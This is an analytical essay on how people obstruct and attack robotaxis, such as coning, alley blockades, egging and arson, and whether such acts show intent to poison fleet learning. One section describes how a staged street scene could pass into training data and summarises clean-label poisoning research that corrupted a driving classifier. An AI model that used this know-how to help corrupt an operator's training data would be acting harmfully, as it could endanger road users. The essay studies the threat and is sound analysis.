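# Public interference with robotaxis as evidence about who would manipulate fleet learning

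## How could a scene staged in the street reach the data that trains a fleet?

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with no human driver on board. Passengers order one through a phone app, and software steers it using data from its sensors. Waymo, one of the main US operators, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). By its own count in *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, which together drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Its American competitors include Zoox, Tesla and Motional.

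People have put traffic cones on robotaxis in protest, boxed them in, slashed their tyres and set them on fire. Interference here means any deliberate physical act that stops, damages, misleads or exploits a robotaxi, whatever its aim. The damage is usually limited to one car. But operators also practise fleet learning, which means they use recordings from many deployed vehicles to improve the software that all of them then run. A staged scene, a situation that someone arranges on the street so that a vehicle will meet it and react, might therefore affect cars that were never near it. How likely anyone is to try this depends partly on what happens to a recording after the car has driven off.

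### From one street to the whole fleet

Suppose a robotaxi turns a corner at night and stops at four cones across its lane, with no roadworks behind them. If it is a Waymo, its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) have recorded the approach, the cones and perhaps the person who put them there.

The car may do the first filtering. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the vehicle records data when an event triggers it and does light processing, while data centres do the heavy training and send back updated models. At Waymo, a separate AI model called the Critic then searches driving logs for poor behaviour, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Feedback from riders and communities also points engineers to problems, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous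 Miles* (2026). The company could therefore learn of the four cones both from the Critic, because the car blocked a lane, and from a passenger's complaint.

The next step is selection, which removes almost all of the recorded driving. Waymo's researchers have published figures for a research dataset, *WOD-E2E*, though these may not match the company's production pipeline. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations, using fixed rules and an AI model that interprets images and text. The search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving. The search categories included construction zones, pedestrians and foreign objects on the road, so an odd arrangement of cones would be relevant to the search. *nuReasoning* (2026), another dataset of unusual driving scenes,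 started with more than 100,000 half-minute clips and ended with 20,000. Experts accepted 81.72% of the clips selected by an automatic screen. In both projects, a person reviewed each clip before it was included and could have rejected one they recognised as a prank.

Once Waymo has chosen a recording, automatic labelling software sorts its contents. Waymo explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it generates "improved, alternative behaviors" from the events that the Critic flags, and uses these as training data. On that account, the person in the street creates the situation, but the driving software learns from a response that Waymo supplies and does not simply copy what the car did in front of the cones. Xu and colleagues did something comparable by hand for part of their dataset, having expert labellers score three possible five-second paths through a critical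 moment from 0 to 10.

Simulation can also extend and vary a recorded event. Waymo (2026) has shown a simulation that starts from a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and continues with model-generated camera and lidar images. The four cones could likewise become the start of a virtual drive with different traffic or weather. Waymo trains its software in such simulations by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model for its actions. Zoox also replays real scenarios in simulation, according to its supplier NVIDIA, using data from test vehicles with the same sensors as its robotaxis.

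The last step before release is testing. Waymo runs the revised software in its simulator, uses the Critic to check that the fix works, and releases the new version only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. The Next Web (2026) reported that Zoox searches in simulation for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then weights the results by how often its fleet meets those conditions. Every car that receives the update then runs software that the night with the cones may have influenced, if only slightly.

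A staged scene can also affect the software more directly, through engineers who investigate it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes an unstaged example. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle met heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene that had no cones around it. That one event led Zoox to look for the root cause, review how often similar events happened, and work on a software update between 22 June and 8 July. The review of similar events could work against a prankster, though, because a scene that occurs at only one address invites suspicion.

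Tesla's fleet learning draws on a larger pool because its customers' cars contribute too. According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), Tesla had logged nearly 6 billion miles with its driver-assistance software by the end of September 2025. Its chief executive has said that safe unsupervised driving requires roughly 10 billion miles of training data. A few staged minutes would be a tiny share of that, although the way data is selected can give rare scenes far more weight in training than they have on the road.

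The operators leave large gaps in their accounts of this process. In its two long accounts of the loop, Waymo does not state how many events it flags, what share of them enters training, or how long it keeps a recording. It also doesn't mention any check for staged scenes. It may have a good filter that it prefers not to advertise, or it may have none. Outsiders also have little way to judge the simulators. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that one developer, Waabi, gave its own simulator a realism score of 99.7%, while other companies shared no similar measurement.

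### The people who advise the car

If the car cannot work out how to get past the cones, it can call on remote assistance, in which company staff advise it from a distance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives an example in which a car meets an unusual layout at a construction site and sends a question to an agent, who confirms which lane the cones close. The agent can watch live video from the outside cameras, rewind it, recommend a lane or draw a path. The driving software keeps control and can reject the advice. About 70 such agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for roughly 43 vehicles.

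The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, collected answers from seven companies in 2026 about their use of remote staff. All seven refused to say how often their staff step in. Tesla said its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, whereas remote staff in the industry generally leave steering and braking to the software. The companies also assured the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cited a federal investigation which found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Remote staff also can't resolve every stop. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got into the car and drove it out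 of the way.

According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, each time a robotaxi uses remote assistance, it adds to a database from which the cars can learn, and the company can share that information across the fleet. Waymo does not say in its descriptions of its own service whether remote agents' answers become training data. If an operator does train on them, a staged scene could enter the training data with an agent's judgement attached. The agent also has an early chance to catch the trick, since they can rewind the video and may see someone carrying the cones into the road.

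### Data poisoning and the aims that resemble it

In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples (NIST, the US standards institute, 2025), so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning can make a model worse at everything or change its behaviour only in a few chosen cases, which is harder to notice. NIST also describes "clean-label" poisoning, where the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. A staged scene fits that description, because the company or its software determines what the recording shows and what the right response would have been.

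Most research on data poisoning assumes an attacker with far more access than someone in the street would have. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) assumes access to the stream of recorded data, for instance through a compromised logging system or an insider who can write to the files. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also focuses on attackers who inject, delete or alter data, or who take control of the pipeline that carries it. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to a staged street scene. They changed roadside objects in a driving simulator, left the data files alone and assumed honest human labellers. A traffic-light classifier retrained in those surroundings learned a false association, and its accuracy fell once they rearranged the objects. This shows that a staged scene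 can corrupt training in principle. But they attacked one small classifier in a simulated town and knew when retraining was under way, whereas today's operators put several rounds of selection, correction and testing between recording a scene and deploying a model trained on it.

Someone who sets four cones in front of a robotaxi could have any of three aims. The simplest is to stop the car, which happens within seconds and would work even if the operator kept no recording.

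Another aim is to create evidence against the operator. Someone with this aim needs the car to fail on camera and needs other people, such as a regulator, a newspaper, neighbours or online viewers, to hear about it. They may sincerely want the software to change. But publicly pressing a company to correct a fault is different from slipping examples into its training data, because the company knows what it is responding to and chooses the correction itself.

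The remaining aim is to change what the fleet learns. A person with this aim would succeed only if the recording passed through selection, correction and testing with the desired lesson intact. The effect would appear weeks or months later, in cars that meet no cones, and the person would have almost no way to tell whether it had worked. A bystander's video would look the same whichever of the three aims the person had, and the car's own recording very likely would too.

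### Five questions for each case

NIST sorts attackers by their goals, their capabilities and their knowledge. Adapted to the street, that gives five questions to put to any documented episode:

1. Did the person have a motive to interfere with this operator's cars?
2. Did the person know how the car would react?
3. What did the person have access to: the street, the passenger seat, or the company's data?
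4. Did the person repeat the act?
5. Did the person intend any effect on what the fleet learns?

An invented case shows how they work. A man lives on a narrow street that robotaxis use as a short cut, and his motive is to make them avoid it. Every evening for a month he pulls two bins into the road and watches the cars stop, wait and back out. He knows how the cars react but has no idea what the company records. He has access to the street and, like anybody else, to the complaints line. He has repeated the act about thirty times at one address.

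Only his intent remains unclear. If he wants tonight's cars to turn round, he is stopping cars, but if he has told a friend that the fleet will learn to stay away, he is attempting data poisoning, however poor his chances. In both cases he is a motivated manipulator, a person with a reason to stage scenes against a fleet and the will to do so. Even if the cars stopped coming, that would not show which he intended, because Waymo updates its maps continuously and an operator could take a troublesome street off its routes without retraining anything.

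In most real episodes, the people involved will not have intended to poison the training data, or their intent will be unknown. Their actions are still useful evidence because a would-be poisoner in the street, like a protester or a vandal, has to go out, obstruct a vehicle that is filming in every direction, risk arrest, and come back. Repetition is especially important because clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also control the labels, as NIST notes in its discussion of hidden triggers. Someone who gives up after one evening is therefore a poor candidate for carrying out such an attack. Documented interference gives a rough measure of how many people will accept this effort and risk, and for how long.

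Public interference with robotaxis is a poor measure of intent to poison training data, and it could overstate or understate that intent. Stopping a car has an immediate, visible effect, and many people who enjoy that would never work for a month towards an effect they could not see. But public records over-represent people who wanted an audience or caused obvious trouble. Somebody who hoped to corrupt the training data would have good reason to make the scene look ordinary and tell no one.

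## Who blocks robotaxis with cones, and what do they want?

Coning means placing a traffic cone on or around a robotaxi to make it stop. It costs almost nothing and takes no technical skill, so any patient person can do it many times. Journalists have documented three campaigns closely enough to compare them. In San Francisco, activists coned cars before and after a regulator's vote. In Santa Monica, neighbours of two charging lots blocked robotaxis with cones, their own cars and their bodies. In Denver, Waymo has linked one unidentified man to about 30 incidents involving cones and eggs.

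### San Francisco: the Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel is an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against the dominance of cars and for cycling, walking and public transport. It held street protests before it turned to robotaxis. In 2022, according to Mission Local (2023), its members blocked vehicles parked in bicycle lanes, using signs that apologised for the delay. They also made about two dozen signs for bus stops they thought people would miss.

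On 5 July 2023 the group announced a "Week of Cone" online, ahead of a California Public Utilities Commission decision due on 13 July. The commission was to decide whether Waymo and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, could expand to all of San Francisco and begin charging fares. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, quoted the group's video, in which the activists accused the companies of blocking buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic. They told viewers to make sure that a car was empty before coning it, and added that "anyone can do it". By 10 July the video was no longer on TikTok, but people were still sharing it on other platforms. TikTok did not answer Taylor's questions about its removal.

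A Mission Local reporter joined four members on the evening of 8 July, their fourth night out that week. They rode bicycles with cones in the front baskets and went where they expected to find robotaxis. Between 9.30 and 11 p.m. they stopped three, a Waymo and two Cruises. They had stopped about ten on their best night that week. Each Cruise car had its own name, so they knew they had sometimes caught the same one twice. In their experience, company staff could reach a stopped car within ten minutes.

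The group had rules meant to keep the protest provocative but not disruptive. Members avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of an intersection, said they left alone any cone that marked a real hazard, and tried not to stop cars with passengers. But the windows of one Waymo were too dark to see through, and a woman inside swore at them as they tried to put a cone on it. Afterwards they agreed to say "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

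The group's stated aim was to protest against the use of the city as a testing ground, and it openly wanted an audience. An organiser told the American broadcaster NPR, in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), that they had wanted "a funny image that could captivate people": a car backed by billions of dollars, disabled by a common traffic cone. Within days one of the group's posts had about 4.6 million views, and some 35 media outlets had asked for interviews. The coning drew attention to a case against the operators that the group also made by cataloguing hundreds of blunders and near misses by robotaxis that nobody had coned.

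Waymo said the group misunderstood how its cars worked, called coning vandalism and said it would report any unsafe interference to the police. Cruise said that obstructing its cars interfered with free rides for late-night workers and meals for people in need, and risked causing congestion. It also told Taylor that the pranksters had little impact on its fleet. This is plausible because, by KQED's figures, the two companies had about 400 cars on the streets at night, so ten short stops in an evening would have been a small disruption.

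The activists found the point about congestion harder to answer, because a coned car blocks the street just as a stalled one does. San Francisco's transport agency, which had itself complained about disabled robotaxis, declined to endorse anything that might increase their number. But the city's police and fire departments shared the group's complaint, and told NPR that self-driving cars had got in the way of rescue operations 55 times in six months.

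Despite the protest, the commission voted 3–1 that summer to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours. Members of Safe Street Rebel kept coning cars, and NPR reported dozens of incidents over a few months. Cruise later lost its state permits for reasons unrelated to the coning. KQED reported in 2024 that the loss followed a crash whose severity the company had allegedly played down to regulators.

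It was unclear whether coning was a crime. The police had not given Mission Local an answer, and the activists insisted on anonymity with NPR because they weren't sure either. Neither outlet reported an arrest. According to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, prosecutors have since charged a man with vandalising several Waymos and allege that he put a cone on one car's sensors. That case is about damage and has no reported link to the group.

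### Santa Monica: stacking at the charging lots

In Santa Monica, west of Los Angeles, the dispute started with noise. Waymo charges, cleans and services 56 cars around the clock at two lots on Broadway, next to homes. Another company, Voltera, operates the chargers. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) dates the start of operations to November 2024, while the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026) dates the lots' opening to January 2025. Neighbours complained of reversing beeps, humming, flashing lights, workers' voices and traffic in the alley. One mother said in a sworn statement, quoted in Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a 'public nuisance'*, that the noise woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week when several cars stopped in the alley.

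The city had approved the charging stations, but officials did not know until the complaints arrived that a fleet would use them all night. At first they could do little. Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints* explained that the noise was within local limits and that federal and state rules require electric cars to make a warning sound when they reverse.

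In late January 2025 one resident lost patience and stood in front of the robotaxis, or walked very slowly ahead of them, at the far end of the alley. He later told The Samohi, the local high school's student newspaper, that he relied on the cars having no driver and on Waymo having programmed them "pretty well to not run you over". Residents came to call it "stacking" when someone blocks robotaxis on their way to a charging lot so that they queue. The resident said his goal "was to do anything that could somehow cause Waymo to stop operating."

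Other residents used orange cones to keep cars out of the alleys and lots, stood in the entrances, or stopped their own cars in the way. Nobody has published a count of these blockades. Waymo had called the police on residents six times by about the end of May 2025, but that number depends more on how much the company was willing to tolerate than on how often people blocked its cars. At least one confrontation turned physical. A resident told The Samohi that a neighbour used cones to keep the robotaxis from leaving, a lot worker moved the cones, and the two hit each other.

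Waymo first tried to stop the blocking in 2025, when it asked a court for a temporary restraining order against one resident who, it claimed, had harassed workers and blocked its cars. The court refused. By The Samohi's account, Waymo's case against the first stacker also drew the Los Angeles Times and other outlets to the dispute, so the company may have given him publicity he had lacked. The police had arrested nobody when The Independent's *Waymo sues Santa Monica for trying to stop it charging driverless cars* appeared in December 2025.

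The company also limited working hours at the lots, bought quieter equipment and planted trees as a screen, according to CBS News' *Court halts overnight Waymo charging at Santa Monica Broadway lots*. It worked with federal regulators to reduce the reversing sound and turned off most vehicle lights in the lots overnight. According to The Independent, the city is understood to have acknowledged in September 2025 that noise complaints had subsided.

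Any truce was short. City officials met Waymo, Voltera and the landlords in October 2025 and asked what they could do about the activity at night. The city's lawyer told The Samohi that officials heard little for about a month. In November the council voted 6–0 to order an end to overnight operations. The two sides kept talking, and the city proposed eight or ten changes as an alternative to closure, including keeping cars out of the alleys at night and spreading them over a wider area. According to the city's lawyer, Waymo said that spreading the cars out would be too burdensome. Waymo says the city wouldn't authorise simple improvements and was now objecting to the company's use of an alley that the city's own transport department had asked it to use. On 17 December Waymo sued to block the order. A week later the city filed its own suit, asking a court to declare the lots a public nuisance,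 which is broadly an activity that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort.

### Who caused the noise?

The stacking became evidence in April 2026, when the city was seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain Waymo until the trial. Waymo asked for more time to gather evidence against the injunction. It argued that the city's main witnesses had worked together to disrupt its operations, so causing much of the congestion and noise they complained about.

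Waymo's main evidence, according to The Samohi, was a group chat called the "stacking committee". Many of the 12 residents who had given statements for the city had been members. Waymo's lawyers subpoenaed the residents' photographs, their messages to the city and the police, and any documents about slowing or blocking the cars. One resident said she had spent about 16 hours responding to her subpoena and felt that Waymo was treating her like a criminal. The city's lawyer replied that Waymo had taken text messages out of context and that there was no evidence residents had manufactured the problem.

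The details of the chat come from a student newspaper's summary of a contested court case, so they should be read with some caution. If the name is right, several neighbours at least talked about stacking as something they had in common. But being in the chat doesn't show that someone stood in an alley to block cars, and The Samohi reported that there was reliable proof of stacking against only one of the residents who had given statements. The group could have been sympathisers with one or two active blockers, or a larger group whose members took turns without being caught.

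Waymo's argument about cause is partly right. A line of robotaxis in a narrow alley makes noise, but one of the city's witnesses told The Samohi that the cars beep when they have to back away from an obstruction, so anyone who blocked the alley could have added to the beeping.

It is unclear from the dates how much of the problem this explains. The first stacker says he began because the city had taken no action, which puts the nuisance before the blocking. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'* (2026) supports his account, tracing the first reports of disruption to October 2024. But Palisades News relays a claim that complaints to the city began in February 2025, a few days or weeks after he started. The content of the complaints is a better reason to doubt Waymo, because residents also objected to vacuuming, workers' conversations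 and the glare of the lots, none of which depends on a queue in the alley.

On 27 July 2026 the judge ordered Waymo to stop operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. He rejected its arguments that the residents who blocked access were the real nuisance, that its permits protected it, and that noise within the legal limits could not be a nuisance. He recognised that the parties had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Appeals Overnight Recharging Ban in Santa Monica* (2026). But he found that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day.

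The city only had to show a reasonable probability of winning at this stage (City of Santa Monica, *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations*, 2026). The ruling strongly suggests that blaming the neighbours will not work as a defence, but it isn't a final finding about how much of the congestion they caused.

Waymo appealed within days. On 7 August the judge refused to suspend his order during the appeal, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026). A week later the state Court of Appeal suspended it, at first temporarily. The city pointed out that it had not yet submitted its opposition when the court ruled, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo wins temporary appeal* (2026). Waymo told the city that it would resume overnight charging the same evening.

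In September, after receiving the city's arguments, the appeal court extended the suspension until the appeal ends. For the neighbours, this meant that after nearly two years of complaints, blockades and litigation, the cars could again charge all night. Hall wrote that the court had "overturned" the injunction, but the order he quotes only suspends it. The appeal court has not ruled that the judge was wrong, and the nuisance case is still heading for trial. Before the suspension, the trial judge had also set a conference for 23 October to review possible improvements at the lots.

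### Denver: about 30 incidents and one suspect

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. By late November, it had linked one man to about 30 incidents there. The Denver Post and Denverite, a local news site, reported the case on 24 November, and other outlets then retold it.

Drawing on those reports, Tangermann (2026) writes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man pulls up in a Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi, sets out cones so that it cannot drive on, and throws eggs at it, sometimes without leaving his seat. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he occasionally drives off and leaves the cones in place. The police have photographs and video of a bearded man with a ponytail, apparently in his forties, but have not publicly identified him.

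Unlike the San Francisco activists, the Denver man does not seem to check whether a car is empty. One passenger filmed an attack from inside the car, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which cites the New York Times. The passenger said he was more shocked than scared and doubted that the man had noticed him.

The figure of 30 comes from a Waymo investigator, who told a Denver detective that the company had recorded about 30 incidents with the same suspect. Waymo sought charges in seven of them. Tangermann writes that the man egged Waymos seven times in October, but that number probably comes from the cases Waymo took to the police, which Jalopnik and Attack of the Fanboy both put at seven. Waymo's footage is good evidence of what happened to its cars, but the claim that one man was responsible for all 30 incidents depends on the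 company's own matching of its recordings.

A deputy district attorney initially concluded that criminal charges were not appropriate and called the dispute a civil matter. A spokesman for the office said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Waymo disagreed, having taken the cars out of service for professional cleaning at a total cost of about $2,000.

The disagreement is about whether a mess that costs money to remove counts as damage. A former US attorney for Colorado thinks the cleaning costs probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief, according to HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a weak source because it condenses another outlet's story. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the man knowingly damaged someone else's property.

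The office then changed what it was willing to look into, though it had not decided to charge anyone. Its spokesman told Denverite that staff were collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way "to make this behavior stop". On 3 December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still examining whether the man's actions amounted to a crime they could prosecute.

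His motive is unknown, and the published accounts include no explanation from him. The Corolla is registered to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing service that competes with Waymo. Jalopnik treats this as an explanation of his anger, while Tangermann calls the motive hazy and suggests a grudge as one possibility. The registration does not establish who was renting the car or whether the man drove for Lyft. A Lyft driver losing fares to robotaxis would have a reason to resent them, but he might also be doing this for fun. The eggs are weak evidence too. They do not help stop the car, which suggests contempt or amusement, but they keep it off the road until someone cleans it, which a competitor might want.

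### A dependable reaction, used repeatedly

The table puts the five questions about motive, knowledge, access, repetition and intent to each campaign.

| Question | San Francisco | Santa Monica | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to interfere? | Opposition to the expansion of robotaxis | Noise, light and traffic from the charging lots | Unknown, possibly competition for fares |
| Knowledge of the car's reaction? | Yes: it stops when someone puts a cone on it | Yes: it will not drive into a person or an obstacle | Yes: it stays put behind a car and cones |
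| Access? | The street | The street, the alley and the lot entrances | The street |
| Repetition? | Dozens of incidents by one group | Repeated blocking, with no reliable count | About 30 incidents, by Waymo's count |
| Intended effect on fleet learning? | None stated | None stated | None known |

In each city, people found something the car would do almost every time, and they used it repeatedly without needing to know why it worked. Waymo told members of the San Francisco group that they misunderstood the cars, but the cars stopped anyway. Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered NPR's question about why a cone could disable their cars.

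Cones may work partly because of how developers weigh mistakes. Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Irvine, studied open-source driving software, which may differ from what Waymo and Cruise used. He told NPR that such software can make a car behave as conservatively as possible, because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, the car sometimes fails to drive normally when it would be safe to do so. An operator can't simply remove that caution, because the same reaction that lets a resident hold up a robotaxi in an alley also protects a child who runs into the road. Cones still helped trap Waymos in Denver more than three years after the Week of Cone, though there they stood on the road, with a car in front, rather than on the bonnet.

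That sort of knowledge is enough to stop a car, but data poisoning would also require some idea of how the company selects and labels its recordings. Nothing in the accounts of these campaigns suggests that anyone had or sought this information. The San Francisco activists come closest, since the group included a good number of tech workers and compared its operation to the "original notion of hacking", by which they seem to have meant a playful misuse of technology in public. But they posted a video of the method and took a reporter along, and someone trying to slip misleading examples into a company's data would probably avoid that kind of attention.

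The San Francisco activists and the Denver man also had a practical reason not to want the fleet to learn from them. Their trick depended on the cars continuing to react the same way, and it would have stopped working if Waymo's software had learned to recognise a prankster's cone and drive around it.

The Santa Monica residents are different because many of them wanted a lasting change in the cars' behaviour. A fleet that learned to avoid their alley would have given them some of the quiet they were asking for. But they pursued that change openly, through complaints, a petition and the city's lawsuit, and achieved more than anyone could expect to by staging scenes for a training set. Waymo changed its software to reduce the noise, and The Independent reported that the company's talks with the city covered an update that would alter the cars' route to the lots. People who can put this kind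 of pressure on an operator have little reason to try to mislead its software in secret.

Simpler aims can account for everything these people are known to have done. The activists wanted publicity before a vote, the neighbours wanted the lots closed or quieter, and the Denver man, who has not stated an aim, got an immediate result each time he stopped a car. Any of them may also have had aims they didn't mention to reporters.

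The campaigns are better evidence of how much effort and risk people will accept. Some people will go out repeatedly for weeks or months to obstruct robotaxis, even though the cars are filming them. The legal consequences have also been mild. Journalists reported no arrests of Safe Street Rebel's members for coning, Santa Monica's police had made none by December 2025, and Denver's prosecutors had charged nobody by early December 2026. Fear of prosecution may therefore do little to deter a motivated manipulator who leaves the cars undamaged.

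Being recognized by the operator could be a bigger obstacle. Waymo's investigators linked about 30 incidents in Denver to one person or group. Anyone who repeatedly staged scenes to poison training data would leave the same kind of trail of recordings. If a company can group those recordings for the police, it could in principle also keep them out of its training data.

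## Who smashes and burns driverless cars?

A robotaxi stopped by a traffic cone can usually drive on once someone removes the cone. Other people have slashed tyres, kicked in windscreens and burned cars, and it is harder to say what they wanted. Police have identified very few members of the crowds involved, and most of the individuals they arrested have given no public explanation, so much of the press coverage of motive is guesswork by onlookers. Better clues come from what else the attackers damaged, what they shouted or painted, and whether they came back.

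### Crowds that had gathered for something else

At about 10 p.m. on 9 July 2022, people in San Francisco's Mission District surrounded a Waymo, jumped on its bonnet and roof, and spray-painted it. According to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*, the car had come down Dolores Street shortly after the Hill Bomb, a yearly event where hundreds of skateboarders ride down a steep hill and then stay to party. A Waymo employee, who was driving the car manually, got it out of the crowd. The skateboarders had attacked an ordinary SUV on the same street in 2020, which is good evidence that they would have treated most cars this way.

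On 10 February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) describes a video in which people cheer as someone starts breaking the windows with a skateboard. Somebody then threw a firework inside, and the car burned. Firefighters received reports that around 10 people took part. Mollman found it hard to say whether the celebrations had got out of control or the crowd was hostile to robotaxis.

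The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) reports that investigators identified a 14-year-old boy as the suspect and searched his home on 27 March. The District Attorney's office filed charges, and the juvenile probation department was to decide whether to arrest him. Gizmodo's *Cops Say 14-Year-Old Kid Torched Waymo Self-Driving Car* notes that the video shows many people attacking the car, so one boy's explanation could not account for everyone involved. It also notes that someone shouted for others to set the car alight before the firework went in, which suggests encouragement on the spot more than a plan.

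In January 2025, a mob in Los Angeles broke the windows of an empty Waymo, took off a door and removed its Jaguar emblems, according to local news reports quoted in Slashdot's *Bad Week for Unoccupied Waymo Cars*. The car was damaged badly enough to need a tow. Neither Slashdot nor eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*, which places the attack in the Beverly Grove district, gives a motive. The mob may have taken the emblems as souvenirs, but that is only a guess.

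The most destructive episode came on 8 June 2025, during protests in downtown Los Angeles against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (CBS News, 2025) describes footage of five charred Waymos. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) gives Waymo's count of at least six damaged cars, including those that did not burn. No riders or employees were hurt.

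### Did protesters order the cars they burned?

Many people believe that protesters used Waymo's app to call the cars and then set fire to them. Gitlin (2025), in *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids*, reported as fact the next day that people had summoned five cars to the protest, vandalised them all and burned three. Most vandals attack whatever car happens to be there. If that report is right, these protesters chose where the cars went, as a person staging a scene might also want to do.

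The Daily Dot (2025) traced much of the online discussion of the claim to one post on X, from an account that monitors the city's police and fire radio. It said at 8.45 that evening that the police wanted Waymo to shut down the app because "people keep calling them" and setting the cars on fire. A Waymo spokesperson confirmed that the company had done so at the police's request. The request shows that the police were worried about more cars arriving, but not that arsonists had ordered the first ones, since closing the app would have been sensible either way.

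Waymo gave a different account, telling CBS News that it did not believe its cars "were intentionally targeted, but rather happened to be present during the protests." According to NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests*, the company says all five were downtown to serve passengers. It told eWeek that some had been dropping people off nearby, and told Mathews that the riders had got out before the vandalism began. In *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles*, de Guzman and Sutherland (2025) cite a Los Angeles Times report that a group of protesters approached a row of parked Waymos, which also suggests that they found the cars there rather than called them.

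The two accounts are partly compatible, because Waymo's system would treat a car ordered by an arsonist as on its way to serve a passenger. Waymo could probably settle the matter by checking which accounts booked the five cars and whether anyone got in, but it does not seem to have published those details. It also has a commercial reason to say that nobody targeted its cars in particular. Based on the public evidence, protesters may have called some of the cars but probably not all five, and Gitlin's version is more definite than that evidence allows.

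### Symbol, camera or something to burn

People who did not light the fires have offered several reasons for them. De Guzman and Sutherland write that protesters may have wanted to block traffic, seen the cars as part of a police surveillance system, or disliked the company. A transport researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NBC News that demonstrators attack robotaxis as symbols of inequality and of the power of large technology companies, not because the cars drive themselves.

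Surveillance is a plausible grievance. Waymo says each car has 29 cameras, and Los Angeles police had obtained footage from one of its cars for an unrelated hit-and-run investigation. Immigration raids could make people more sensitive to being filmed. But the slogans on the cars, as described in 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025), attacked ICE and did not mention cameras, Waymo or self-driving.

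The other damage that day also makes a grudge against Waymo seem less important as a motive. People burned or vandalised electric rental scooters, set a highway patrol vehicle on fire, and looted a sports shop, a phone shop and an Adidas store. Mathews concluded that it was unclear whether protesters had singled out the robotaxis. The crowd was angry at the federal government, and robotaxis were one of several things it attacked. They were also large, empty and stationary, which made them convenient targets for arson.

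A robotaxi's design also makes it easy to attack. It has no driver to argue with people or speed away, and the caution that let Santa Monica's residents hold up robotaxis also keeps a car in place when a crowd surrounds it. In 2022 an employee drove the Waymo out of the skateboarders' crowd, but the cars in Los Angeles had no driver to do the same. Some activists also argued online that burning a car with nobody in it deserved less outrage than police violence against people. That argument might persuade someone who would never attack an occupied taxi.

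The crowd attacks are mostly evidence that people target robotaxis when they happen to be nearby, though politics was also a motive in June 2025. A person may attack the nearest car and also enjoy that it belongs to a company they dislike. But none of these crowds is known to have gathered to attack robotaxis.

The legal response to the June fires has been slow, and prosecutors do not appear to have publicly charged anyone with burning the robotaxis. NBC News reported no arrests in the first week. At the end of that week the ATF (2025), the federal agency that investigates arson, sent its national team to Los Angeles. Prosecutors did pursue other people over the same protests. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's *District Attorney Hochman Announces Charges Tied to Immigration Protests* (2025) lists assault, theft and vandalism among the charges against more than a dozen people. A Los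 Angeles Times report carried by ArcaMax describes a set of federal charges centred on clashes at a freeway overpass. The Justice Department (2026) later announced a 37-month sentence for a man who had pleaded guilty after throwing rocks and burning debris at highway patrol officers that evening.

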